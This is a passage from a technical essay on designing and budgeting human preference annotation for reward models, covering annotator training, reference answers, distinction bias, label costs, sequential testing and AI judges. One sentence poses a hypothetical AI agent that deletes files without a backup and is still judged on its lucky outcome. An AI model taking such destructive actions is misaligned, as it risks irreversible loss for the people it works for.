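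Untrained people are also more reliable as a group than individually, so a pair with only one label lacks the benefit of averaging. Ares and Varela describe a study of vanilla desserts in which the great majority of consumers couldn't use a rating scale to show differences in texture, yet their average ratings identified the same differences as a trained panel.

Training can include discussion, but annotators should label independently. *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons* (Gooding, Werner and Cărbune, 2023) reports that researchers on an earlier summarization project agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, and on 95% after discussion. The discussion may well have corrected some mistakes, but when two people persuade each other, their labels are closer to one judgment than two, which is why Lawless treats independent judgment as a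 basic principle.

### Teaching annotators to fit the model

Every reward model assumes something about how people choose, and researchers usually look for a formula that fits people better. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) instead changed how people choose so that their choices would fit the formula.

Their participants watched a delivery van move around a grid. It lost a point for each move, gained points for coins and gained 50 for reaching its destination. They learned these values and then compared short stretches of two routes. Suppose one van picks up a coin while driving away from the destination, and the other drives straight toward the destination. The first has the higher score so far, which the researchers call partial return. The second has less regret, which measures how far its moves fall short of the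 best possible play. A person could sensibly prefer either, but a learning algorithm designed for one rule will misinterpret that person's choices if they follow the other.

The researchers randomly assigned people to a control group or to a group nudged towards one of the rules.

| What the researchers changed | People per group | Moved choices towards the score so far? | Moved choices towards better decisions? |
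|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed each route's score or regret | 39–43 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Taught the rule, tested in the same game | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Taught the rule, tested in a new game | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No |
| Reworded the question | 9 | Yes (p < 0.05) | Not significantly |

The display works only when the experimenter already knows the correct rewards, so training and rewording are the practical options. In training, people heard the rule explained, calculated it themselves, and worked through practice pairs, twelve with feedback. In the rewording experiment, the control group was asked "Which path do you prefer?" and the others were asked either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

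In another version, tunnels sent the van to random places. The researchers reused the decision-making question and added another, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" Neither question significantly moved people towards the rule it was meant to favor, and the new one significantly moved them towards a different rule. The researchers had chosen the wordings for the main experiment by ranked-choice vote among themselves. Evidently a question needs to be tested with real annotators, even if it sounds sensible to the people who wrote it.

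The evidence for rewording is weaker than its p-value suggests. The test compares individual answers, but each person gave up to 50. If one person's answers had a correlation of 0.043, as in the earlier 2-AFC example, the variance would be about three times as large and the effect would probably not be significant. The training results are stronger, but the trained groups also saw a different question from the control group, such as "which path has the highest score so far?" The experiment therefore can't separate the effects of training and wording.

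A definite rule did make choosing easier. Out of 500 answers in each group, the control group said "can't tell" 27 times, compared with 3 times for people taught the score rule and 9 for those taught the decision rule. (The researchers excluded these answers.)

This training did not guarantee a better reward model. People taught to judge by the score so far did follow that rule, but an algorithm that learned from their choices by assuming the same rule performed comparatively poorly. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of recovering the rewards from that kind of data. When asked how often they agreed with the rule, these participants averaged 4.2 on a seven-point scale, compared with 6.3 for people taught the decision rule. Their labels, much like a trained panel's ratings, measured something the researchers had defined rather than the participants' own preferences.

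The decision rule didn't carry over to a new game. One explanation Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give is mental fatigue. People in that group did find it harder to focus, but their average rating was only 2.4 on a scale where 7 meant "very difficult". The researchers' other explanation seems at least as likely: people already tended to follow the rule without training, so there was less room to improve.

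These rules give the same verdict when a language model gives a single reply, as the paper acknowledges. They can give different verdicts when annotators compare long transcripts of an AI agent at work. For example, an agent might make a bad decision by deleting files without a backup, but still get a good outcome because it happens to lose nothing. An annotator asked only which transcript is "better" has to guess whether to judge the decision or the outcome.

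### Hidden references and magnified flaws

Audio and image researchers also judge differences near the limit of perception and have concentrated on how to present them. The International Telecommunication Union's recommendation ITU-R BS.1116 covers audio systems with small impairments. A listener can switch freely between three recordings, A, B and C, and knows that A is the original. One of B and C is the original again and the other is the processed version, but neither the listener nor the experimenter knows which is which.

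The listener grades B and C from 5.0 (no audible impairment) to 1.0 (very annoying). The result is the processed version's grade minus the hidden original's, so grades of 4.2 and 5.0 give −0.8. A listener who often marks down the original by mistake gets differences scattered around zero, and the analyst can drop that listener's results. The recommendation also calls for expert listeners, a training phase and short sessions.

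BS.1116 is a procedure, so evidence of what a reference adds has to come from experiments. In *Unspecified duo-trio tests can be as powerful as the specified 2-AFC* (2016), 263 untrained people compared iced teas with a constant reference. If they tasted the reference twice first and again between the two samples, they could do a duo-trio test as if it were a 2-AFC. At a d′ of 0.5, that change of strategy would cut the judgments needed from about 3,100 to 79.

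JPEG AIC-3, a method for judging high-quality compressed images, makes flaws easier to see. Viewers compare two compressed versions of a picture with the original and say which is more distorted. In the "boosted" comparisons, the software enlarges the picture, amplifies every difference from the original and switches rapidly between the original and the compressed version, so that flaws flicker. If a pixel has a brightness of 100 in the original and 103 after compression, doubling the difference changes the 103 to 106.

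The researchers who developed boosting found that it made people more sensitive to small distortions, so fewer answers were needed for equally accurate results. Doubling d′ in a 2-AFC task cuts the number of judgments needed to roughly a quarter. But boosting also exaggerates how bad the images look, so AIC-3 includes comparisons without boosting and uses them to convert the boosted results back to the scale of normal viewing.

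### Differences that matter only side by side

The need for that conversion reflects a wider problem with sensitive comparisons. People who see two options together overestimate how much the difference will matter when they experience only one. The psychologists Christopher Hsee and Jiao Zhang named this "distinction bias" in 2004.

In one of their experiments, people imagined having published a book of poems. Those who considered several sales figures together expected to be noticeably happier selling 240 copies than 80. When people considered only one figure each, their expected happiness hardly differed between 80, 160 and 240 copies, though it was clearly lower for no sales at all. Comparing figures exaggerated the effect of selling more copies far more than the effect of selling some rather than none.

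Chatbot users usually see only one response, so a reward model trained on side-by-side labels could learn to reward a fourth example or a slightly warmer greeting whose absence no user would notice. Ares and Varela raise a similar objection to paired comparisons and triangle tests of food, because consumers rarely taste two batches at once.

The objection is much weaker for accuracy. A wrong dose harms users even if they don't notice the error, so developers want a side-by-side comparison to expose it. The objection matters most for qualities such as tone, length and layout, whose value depends entirely on how readers react to them.

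Magnification can also change which response wins. Suppose response A is clearer by 0.8 in units of d′, and response B is better phrased by 0.3.

| Presentation | Advantage to A | Choose A |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reading | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 | 64% |
| Both differences doubled | 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0 | 76% |
| Only phrasing made three times as noticeable | 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1 | 47% |

Annotators pick the better response more reliably when every difference between the two responses is doubled. Magnifying only the differences in phrasing can lead them to prefer the worse response, and collecting more labels would only make that wrong result look more certain. Image software can amplify all differences from an original image by the same factor, but nobody knows how to do that for text.

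### Marking the passages that differ

Highlighting the differences between two responses, as software does when it compares versions of a document, makes them easier to see. This suits drafts that are mostly identical, where an annotator might otherwise overlook an added or missing "not". With two independently written responses, nearly all the text would be highlighted. Even with similar drafts, highlighting gives a changed comma the same color as a changed fact. It therefore emphasizes differences regardless of their importance, which encourages distinction bias.

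Gooding and colleagues tested a new interface with six trained in-house annotators who had spent six months choosing the best of five summaries of an article. The interface let them click a word to highlight it wherever it appeared in the article and the summaries. They judged 500 articles with the old interface and 500 with the new one, and three annotators judged each article. Agreement, measured by average kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), fell from 0.59 with the old interface to 0.46 with the new one, but recovered to 0.52 over the last 100 annotations.

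Highlighting may not have caused the fall in agreement. With the new interface, annotators also had to rank the best summaries, choosing how many to include, which is harder than picking one, and they had no previous experience with this task. The two annotators who highlighted most also lost less average agreement with their colleagues (0.10 and 0.16) than two of the lighter users (0.20 and 0.23). One annotator never highlighted anything, although all six said the feature was useful.

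The new interface recorded how often annotators changed their top choice before submitting, which was significantly related to how well they agreed. A developer could log such changes at no extra cost to find pairs that may need another label.

A developer who does want to mark passages could use AIC-3's safeguard and have one group of annotators judge a few hundred pairs with the marks and another group judge the same pairs without them. The marks are reducing noise if the same responses win by wider margins with them, but they are changing what people judge if different responses win.

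### Showing a reference answer

A reference answer helps when a question has a correct solution. An annotator who can see the verified result of a calculation doesn't have to redo it. Distinction bias is not a major concern here, because the difference between right and wrong matters even to a user who sees only one response.

Showing annotators a reference response is a poor idea for open-ended requests. BS.1116 works because the original recording is perfect by definition, so any audible departure is a flaw, but no poem or tactful email is perfect in that sense. Annotators would tend to reward whichever response resembled the reference, which users never see. One compromise is to record the annotators' choice first, then show them the reference and let them choose again. The developer can then count how many choices changed and check whether a fact or the style of the reference changed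 them.

### Judging one criterion at a time

Asking separately which response is more accurate, more concise or more formal gives annotators a shared quality to look for, which makes small differences easier to detect, as it does in a 2-AFC test. The words still need explaining, because Ares and Varela report that consumers disagree about what "creamy" means, and "helpful" is surely no clearer. A few example pairs for each criterion would serve as reference samples.

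Separate questions can also miss how qualities combine. Ares and Varela imagine two cups of espresso that a trained panel rates as equally bitter, while consumers find one much too bitter because its foam feels different in the mouth. Similarly, a blunt sentence may be fine in a short reply but seem rude at the end of a long, warm one. Keeping one overall question after the separate ones would catch some of these cases.

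Distinction bias applies here as well, since naming formality makes annotators notice it. But unlike with highlighting, the developer can correct for it by deciding afterwards how much each criterion counts. If users don't care about small differences in formality when they see a single response, the developer can give formality almost no weight, even if annotators detect it reliably.

Those weights would have to come from people who each see only one response. Such ratings are noisier than direct comparisons because some people rate everything highly. If that variation is as large as the noise in a single impression, detecting a d′ of 0.5 takes about 100 ratings of each response on a fine scale, or 200 readings in all. A 2-AFC takes 158. Two hundred is too many for one pair, but the developer can pool pairs that differ in the same way, such as those where only one response has a closing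 summary, and learn from a few hundred users whether the difference matters to them.

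## Spending a fixed annotation budget

Practice for annotators, placebo pairs and repeated votes cost money that could buy labels on new pairs. To compare these ways of spending the budget, a developer needs to know the price of one judgment.

### What a judgment costs

Reading takes up most of an annotator's time. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, timed people comparing two long answers to difficult questions about a document. Each comparison took about seven minutes (419 seconds). Shorter replies take less time to compare. Sessions in the memory study lasted about half an hour and covered setup and 15 pairs, so each pair took less than two minutes. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports between 10 seconds and 5 minutes per pair, at a cost of $0.10 to $0.70.

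Pay varies even more. Prolific, which recruits people for online studies, recommends paying at least $12 an hour and charges companies a 42.8% fee on top, according to Usercall's *Prolific Cost*. The median rate in AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* was $50 an hour on December 5, 2026. The experts for *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) earned $250 an hour, and recruiters were offering attorneys $400, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

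| Annotator | Hourly pay | Seven-minute comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific participant | $12, plus 42.8% fee | $2.00 |
| Median advertised AI-training job | $50 | $5.83 |
| Subject expert | $250 | $29 |
| Attorney | $400 | $47 |

The last three figures exclude any platform fees. Quotes are worth comparing, since AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* found that the best-paying platform typically advertised 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one for the same kind of work. The handbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests $2 to $5 per comparison.

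An annotator paid $2 to compare two responses costs about $1 per response read. At that rate, detecting a d′ of 0.5 costs about $158 with a 2-AFC test, $2,844 with a tetrad test and $8,229 with a triangle test.

Extra questions cost much less when the annotator has already read the responses. CH-Wang and colleagues also had annotators mark the passages they liked and disliked, which took only 9% longer. A language model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, and each rewrite gave a new training pair. In human comparisons, a model trained on these pairs had an Elo rating (a score based on wins and losses) of 1634, against 1465 for one trained on the annotators' choices. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the better model had first been fine-tuned on the finished rewrites. Still, it suggests that developers should collect more than a single choice from an annotator who has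 spent seven minutes reading.

An hour of practice costs about $17 per annotator. If it raised d′ from 0.5 to 0.6, it would pay for itself after about 21 judgments. Adding ten placebo pairs or repeats to every hundred judgments raises the cost by 10%.

### More votes or more pairs?

A second vote on a pair costs as much as a first vote on a new one, because the second annotator also has to read both responses. Majority votes on close pairs improve slowly:

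| Votes on one pair, d′ = 0.5 | Majority is right | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | $2 |
| 3 | 70% | $6 |
| 5 | 75% | $10 |
| 9 | 81% | $18 |
| 15 | 87% | $30 |
| 33 | 95% | $66 |

Settling 1,000 such pairs with 95% accuracy would cost $66,000.

A pilot can show how many votes a set of items needs. *PainterBench* (2026), a benchmark of drawings, planned a pilot with 30 drawings to estimate ρ, the correlation between two people's ratings of the same drawing. To get averages with a reliability of 0.75, meaning that three quarters of their variance reflects real differences between items, each item needs

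k = 3(1 − ρ)/ρ

ratings, rounded up. The benchmark settled on 12. For forced choices at a d′ of 0.5, ρ is (2 × 0.638 − 1)², or 0.076, which gives 37 votes per pair.

A reward model doesn't need every label to be right. Suppose 1,000 different pairs each contain one response with a worked example and one without, and the example improves a response by a d′ of 0.5. With one vote per pair, about 638 votes will go to the response with the example, give or take 30. More than a third of the labels are wrong, but together they leave practically no doubt that people prefer responses with worked examples. A reward model learns from patterns like this and applies them to pairs that nobody has labeled.

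Collecting the same 1,000 votes on 333 pairs would give a less precise answer, because three votes on a muddled pair would all reflect the same muddle. The formula for several answers from one person, 1 + (k − 1)ρ, also applies to several votes on one pair. With three votes per pair and a ρ of 0.1, the developer needs 20% more votes for the same precision. Reducing the three votes to a majority label loses roughly another quarter of the information on a close pair, so a developer who has several votes per pair should train on all of them.

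In *Clean or Annotate*, Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021) compared two ways of spending 12,000 labels on four language tasks. Labeling 12,000 examples once each always did better than labeling 4,000 examples three times each and taking the majority label. The average accuracy was 81.5% against 80.4% for detecting offensive language, and 58.7% against 56.9% for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

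As a compromise, they also labeled 10,000 examples once, trained a model, and bought two more labels for each of the 1,000 examples whose labels least matched the model's predictions. This scored 81.6% and 59.1%, barely better than single labels. A method that corrected for noise without relabeling scored slightly higher, at 81.8% and 59.2%.

Relabeling is probably even less useful on close pairs. Two new votes overturn a wrong label only if both are right, which happens 85% of the time at a d′ of 2 but 41% of the time at 0.5.

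The tasks in that experiment had accepted answers, and their labels may have been less noisy than preferences on close pairs. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) cites an older study of decision trees in which repeated labels worked better when the labels were very noisy.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, provide closer evidence. They used a large reward model in place of human annotators and trained smaller ones on between 600 and 300,000 pairs, with one label per pair. In one condition they added Bradley–Terry noise, which made 33.6% of the labels wrong, close to the error rate at a d′ of 0.5. The quality of the responses the small models selected still rose roughly in line with √log M, where M is the number of pairs. They suspect that noisy labels require more pairs before this pattern becomes clear. They didn't test repeated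 votes, but their result shows that a reward model can learn from single labels when a third of them are wrong at random.

### Where pooling fails

Pooling labels averages out random errors, but not a habit that annotators share, such as rewarding padding. When Afsharrad and colleagues replaced a quarter of their training labels with random ones, their model's RewardBench score fell from 84.3% to 80.4%. With half replaced, it fell to 75.7%, but the model still learned a great deal.

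You can't tell from the reward model's own scores whether it has failed. Wu used reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses. The model trained with half its labels reversed picked no better than chance, yet the scores it gave its picks kept rising as it had more responses to choose from.

Pooling also helps little with rare properties. Suppose that in one pair in 200, the right choice depends on a bug that appears only on leap days. Collecting 79 votes on such bugs from random pairs would take 15,800 comparisons and cost $31,600. If you wrote or found 79 suitable pairs instead, labeling them would cost $158.

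### Labels for testing a reward model

Noisy labels also make differences between reward models look smaller. On pairs with a d′ of 0.5, a model that always picked the better response would agree with only 64% of single votes. A model that picked the better response on 80% of the pairs would agree with 58%, so a 20-point difference in accuracy shrinks to a 5.5-point difference in agreement.

Dorner and Hardt prove that, with a large enough budget, the best way to find the better of two classifiers is to collect one label on each of many items rather than several labels on each of fewer items. Taking the majority of three votes per item widens the measured gap by a factor of at most 1.5, while spending those votes on three times as many items improves precision by a factor of √3, or about 1.73. In the example, detecting the difference with 80% power takes about 400 votes with one per item,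 or 550 with three per item. The rule can fail if label errors favor the worse classifier or if new items are expensive. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reached the same conclusion from real ratings, where one rating per document gave more stable rankings than two ratings on half as many documents.

*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) recommends collecting more ratings on fewer items. In simulations based on ratings of offensive text, five to ten ratings per item were often too few, and as many as 100 could be a better use of a fixed budget. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that accounting for each rater's habits raised the best number of ratings per item from 40 to 100 in one dataset.

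The two recommendations differ because Dorner and Hardt assume that each item has one correct answer, while Homan and colleagues want to predict the spread of opinion. To learn which reward model picks the better response more often, a developer should buy one vote on each of many pairs. Testing whether a model can identify the pairs that divide people takes dozens of votes on each pair.

Agreement about which model is best can also hide disagreement about individual pairs. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compared expert and crowd labels in MultiPref and found that both gave the same ranking of six models, even though they differed on many pairs. The two experts assigned to each pair disagreed with each other 50.1% of the time.

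If only two reward models are being compared, most of the votes are unnecessary, because a vote on a pair where both models make the same choice can't show which is better. The models in the example disagree on a fifth of the pairs, so about 80 votes on those pairs are as informative as 400 spread across all the pairs.

### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

Some pairs are settled long before the last planned vote. In sequential testing, the developer checks the evidence after every vote and stops collecting votes for a pair once the evidence passes a threshold chosen in advance.

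Suppose that, before any votes, A and B are equally likely to be better, and d′ is 0.5. Each vote for A multiplies the odds that A is better by 0.638/0.362, or 1.76, and each vote for B divides them by 1.76, so the odds depend only on the lead, the difference between the two vote counts. If the votes are A, A, B, A, A, then A leads by three, the odds are 1.76³, or 5.5 to 1, and the probability that A is better is 85%.

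Stopping once one response leads by three votes takes 7.5 votes on average, compared with 13 for a fixed-size majority vote with the same accuracy. Waiting for a lead of five gives 94% accuracy after an average of 16 votes, compared with 31 for a fixed-size vote. But if the responses are equally good, reaching a lead of five takes 25 votes on average and the winner is random, so the rule needs a cap, such as nine votes.

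*Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) tested a similar rule by collecting labels for each image from simulated labelers until a confidence score passed a threshold. This let the same budget cover about 23% to 50% more images.

Early stopping can distort training data if the developer records only the share of votes for each response. With a rule that stops at a lead of two, the better response gets an average share of 69% instead of 64%, because every pair that stops at 2–0 looks unanimous. Entering each vote separately in the training loss avoids this.

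Sequential testing is most useful for decisions, such as whether a new model beats the old one, because single labels on new pairs usually teach a reward model more. The fixed test for a d′ of 0.5 takes 79 votes. In the sequential version, each vote for the new model adds ln(0.638/0.5), or 0.244, to a running score, and each vote against it subtracts 0.323. The developer declares a difference if the score reaches 2.77 and stops without declaring one if it falls to −1.56. A model that has won 22 of 30 votes has a score of 2.78 and passes. The sequential test takes about 49 votes on average if the difference is real and 34 if there is none.

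An ordinary significance test isn't designed for repeated checks during data collection. Running one at five evenly spaced points and stopping at the first significant result raises the false alarm rate from 5% to about 14%.

### Choosing which pairs to label

A developer can also use the current reward model to choose the next pairs to label. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) found it best to label pairs with small predicted reward gaps and to spend more of the budget in the early rounds. The finding about small gaps fits the Bradley–Terry model, in which a vote's information about the gap is P(1 − P), where P is the probability that a given response wins. This information is 0.25 when the gap is zero but only 0.08 when it is 2.4.

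However, the annotators in that experiment were simulated, and every pair cost the same. Real people may take longer over close pairs, and habits such as favoring longer responses influence those judgments most. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) accounts for cost and derives a square-root rule. In the simplest rule of this kind, a comparison that costs four times as much gets half as many labels, other things being equal.

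A small predicted gap may mean that the responses are equally good, or that the model hasn't learned what separates them. Labels help much more in the second case. Training several reward models on different samples of the data could help to identify pairs of the second kind, because the models' predictions would tend to differ on them.

*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) suggests having people pick the best of several candidates when human labels are scarce, which puts more effort into each comparison. It estimates that picking the best of N candidates takes at most log₂N comparisons, but log₂N is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament. Finding the best of eight takes seven comparisons. People can scan eight pictures quickly, but reading eight long responses would cost about $8.

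### AI judges for the clear pairs

AI judges are cheap enough to use on every pair. According to the handbook, they cost a tenth as much as human annotators, and the difference can be much larger for short texts. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), people labeled TikTok comments for 8.3 cents each, while GPT-5.2 labeled 25,974 of them for $28, or about a tenth of a cent each.

But a pair that is easy for people to judge may be hard for an AI judge. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, when users had called one response "much better", an AI judge predicted their choice only 59.6% of the time. Automatic judges also favored personalized responses much more often than users did. More AI labels wouldn't fix these problems, so people have to check the labels.

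Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, use a small number of human comparisons to correct AI judges when ranking language models. DIAL works in three steps:

1. It fits a Bradley–Terry model to each AI judge, with an extra term for the judge's preference for whichever response comes first.
2. It finds the pattern of scores that the judges share.
3. It uses the human votes to estimate how closely human preferences follow that pattern.

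With 20 models, 19 score differences have to be estimated if only human votes are used. If human preferences follow the shared pattern exactly, the votes are needed to estimate only one number, so about a nineteenth as many votes give the same expected error. If human preferences deviate from the pattern, some error remains no matter how many people vote. An adaptive version therefore gives the human votes more weight when they conflict with the AI judges.

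Cai and colleagues tested this with 21 AI judges. On Chatbot Arena data, human votes alone didn't reliably produce usable scores until there were 800, while DIAL ranked the models well with fewer. When the researchers limited the AI judgments to 2,000, the adaptive version improved as human votes increased, but the fixed version hardly improved.

DIAL scores whole models, so it doesn't show which of two particular responses is better. For training labels, a developer could show each pair to an AI judge in both orders, keep the label if the judge makes the same confident choice twice, and send the other pairs to people. Suppose 7,000 of 10,000 pairs pass. At 20 cents per AI judgment, judging every pair twice costs $4,000. People label the other 3,000 pairs and a random 700 of those that passed, which costs $7,400 at $2 per pair. The total is $11,400, compared with $20,000 for having people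 label every pair. If people agree with the judge on much less than 90% of the 700, its labels aren't safe to use.

The right mix also depends on the size of the budget. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) priced good labels at $1 and weak ones at 10 cents. On average across five classification tasks, buying only weak labels was best for budgets up to $64, a mixture was best between $64 and $1,024, and buying only good labels was best above that. Unchecked labels can be nearly useless even in very large numbers. *Skywork-Reward-V2* gained almost nothing from 12 million uncurated pairs.

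### A priced plan for 1,000 close pairs

In this plan, Prolific participants compare long responses, and each forced binary choice costs $2.00. The more elaborate protocol uses the two-step question suggested earlier, in which annotators choose a response and then rate how strongly they prefer it. The rating adds about 20 seconds, or 10 cents.

| Item | Quantity | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Half an hour of instructions and practice | 40 annotators | $343 |
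| Pilot: 100 close pairs, two people each | 200 judgments | $420 |
| Pilot: later repeats by the same person, sides swapped | 100 | $210 |
| Pilot: placebo pairs (two paraphrases of one response) | 50 | $105 |
| Pilot: pairs with one padded response | 50 | $105 |
| Random left–right order throughout | – | $0 |
| Main run: one vote on each of the other 900 pairs | 900 | $1,890 |
| Two more votes on 50 doubtful labels | 100 | $210 |
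| **Cost of the protocol** | | **$3,283** |
| Forced binary choice on the same 1,000 pairs and 641 new ones | 1,641 | $3,282 |
| Held-out votes to compare the two | 1,000 | $2,000 |
| **Total** | | **$8,565** |

At the median advertised rate of $50 an hour, the total would be about $25,000.

The pilot comes first because it can stop the developer from paying for a flawed main run:

- At a d′ of 0.5, two people should agree on about 54% of the pairs. Agreement above 64% would suggest that the pairs aren't so close.
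- If people repeat their own choices much more often than they agree with each other, they want different things. The developer should clarify the criteria before buying more votes.
- If at least 32 of the 50 votes on padded pairs go to the padded response, annotators are rewarding length and need different practice.
- If annotators call more than half of the placebo pairs "much better", something in the task is pushing them to report differences.

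In the main run, most pairs get one vote. The extra votes go to pairs where an annotator rated one response "much better" but the prediction of a reward model trained on the rest of the data is very different, because these labels are the most likely to be mistakes.

The strength ratings may not add much. *Command A* (2025) reports that using the extra points on a five-point scale didn't change the ranking of models, though it made annotators more confident in their ratings. Even with ideal annotators, the protocol's 1,300 judgments of real pairs carry only 3% to 17% more information than 1,641 forced choices, depending on the type of noise. That gain alone doesn't justify the extra effort. Practice that raised d′ from 0.50 to 0.55 would add 21%, and removing a habit that annotators share could help more than either the ratings or practice.

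To compare the two approaches, the developer randomly assigns annotators to one or the other. For each resulting dataset, the developer fine-tunes five copies of the same reward model on random resamples and averages their scores. Both sets of models then score 4,000 new close pairs. If the two sets disagree on 1,000 of these pairs, 100 new annotators each judge ten of the disputed pairs by forced choice.

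The protocol justifies its cost if the responses its models choose win at least 527 of the 1,000 votes. The threshold should be slightly higher if votes from the same person tend to agree. The test has about 80% power if the protocol's true share is 54%, which at a d′ of 0.5 means picking the better response in about seven more of every hundred close pairs. A gain of a few percent in information would almost certainly be too small to detect, but also too small to justify a more complicated procedure. Stopping early with sequential bounds would reduce the average number of votes to about 600 if the gain is real and 420 if there is none.

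The new annotators may like padding, so their votes aren't a sufficient test. Both sets of models should also score 200 pairs in which one response is a copy of the other with repetition added. This test requires no human votes. If the protocol's models score the padded version higher more often than the other models do, or if they receive fewer than 527 votes, the developer should keep the forced binary choice and spend the money on new pairs.
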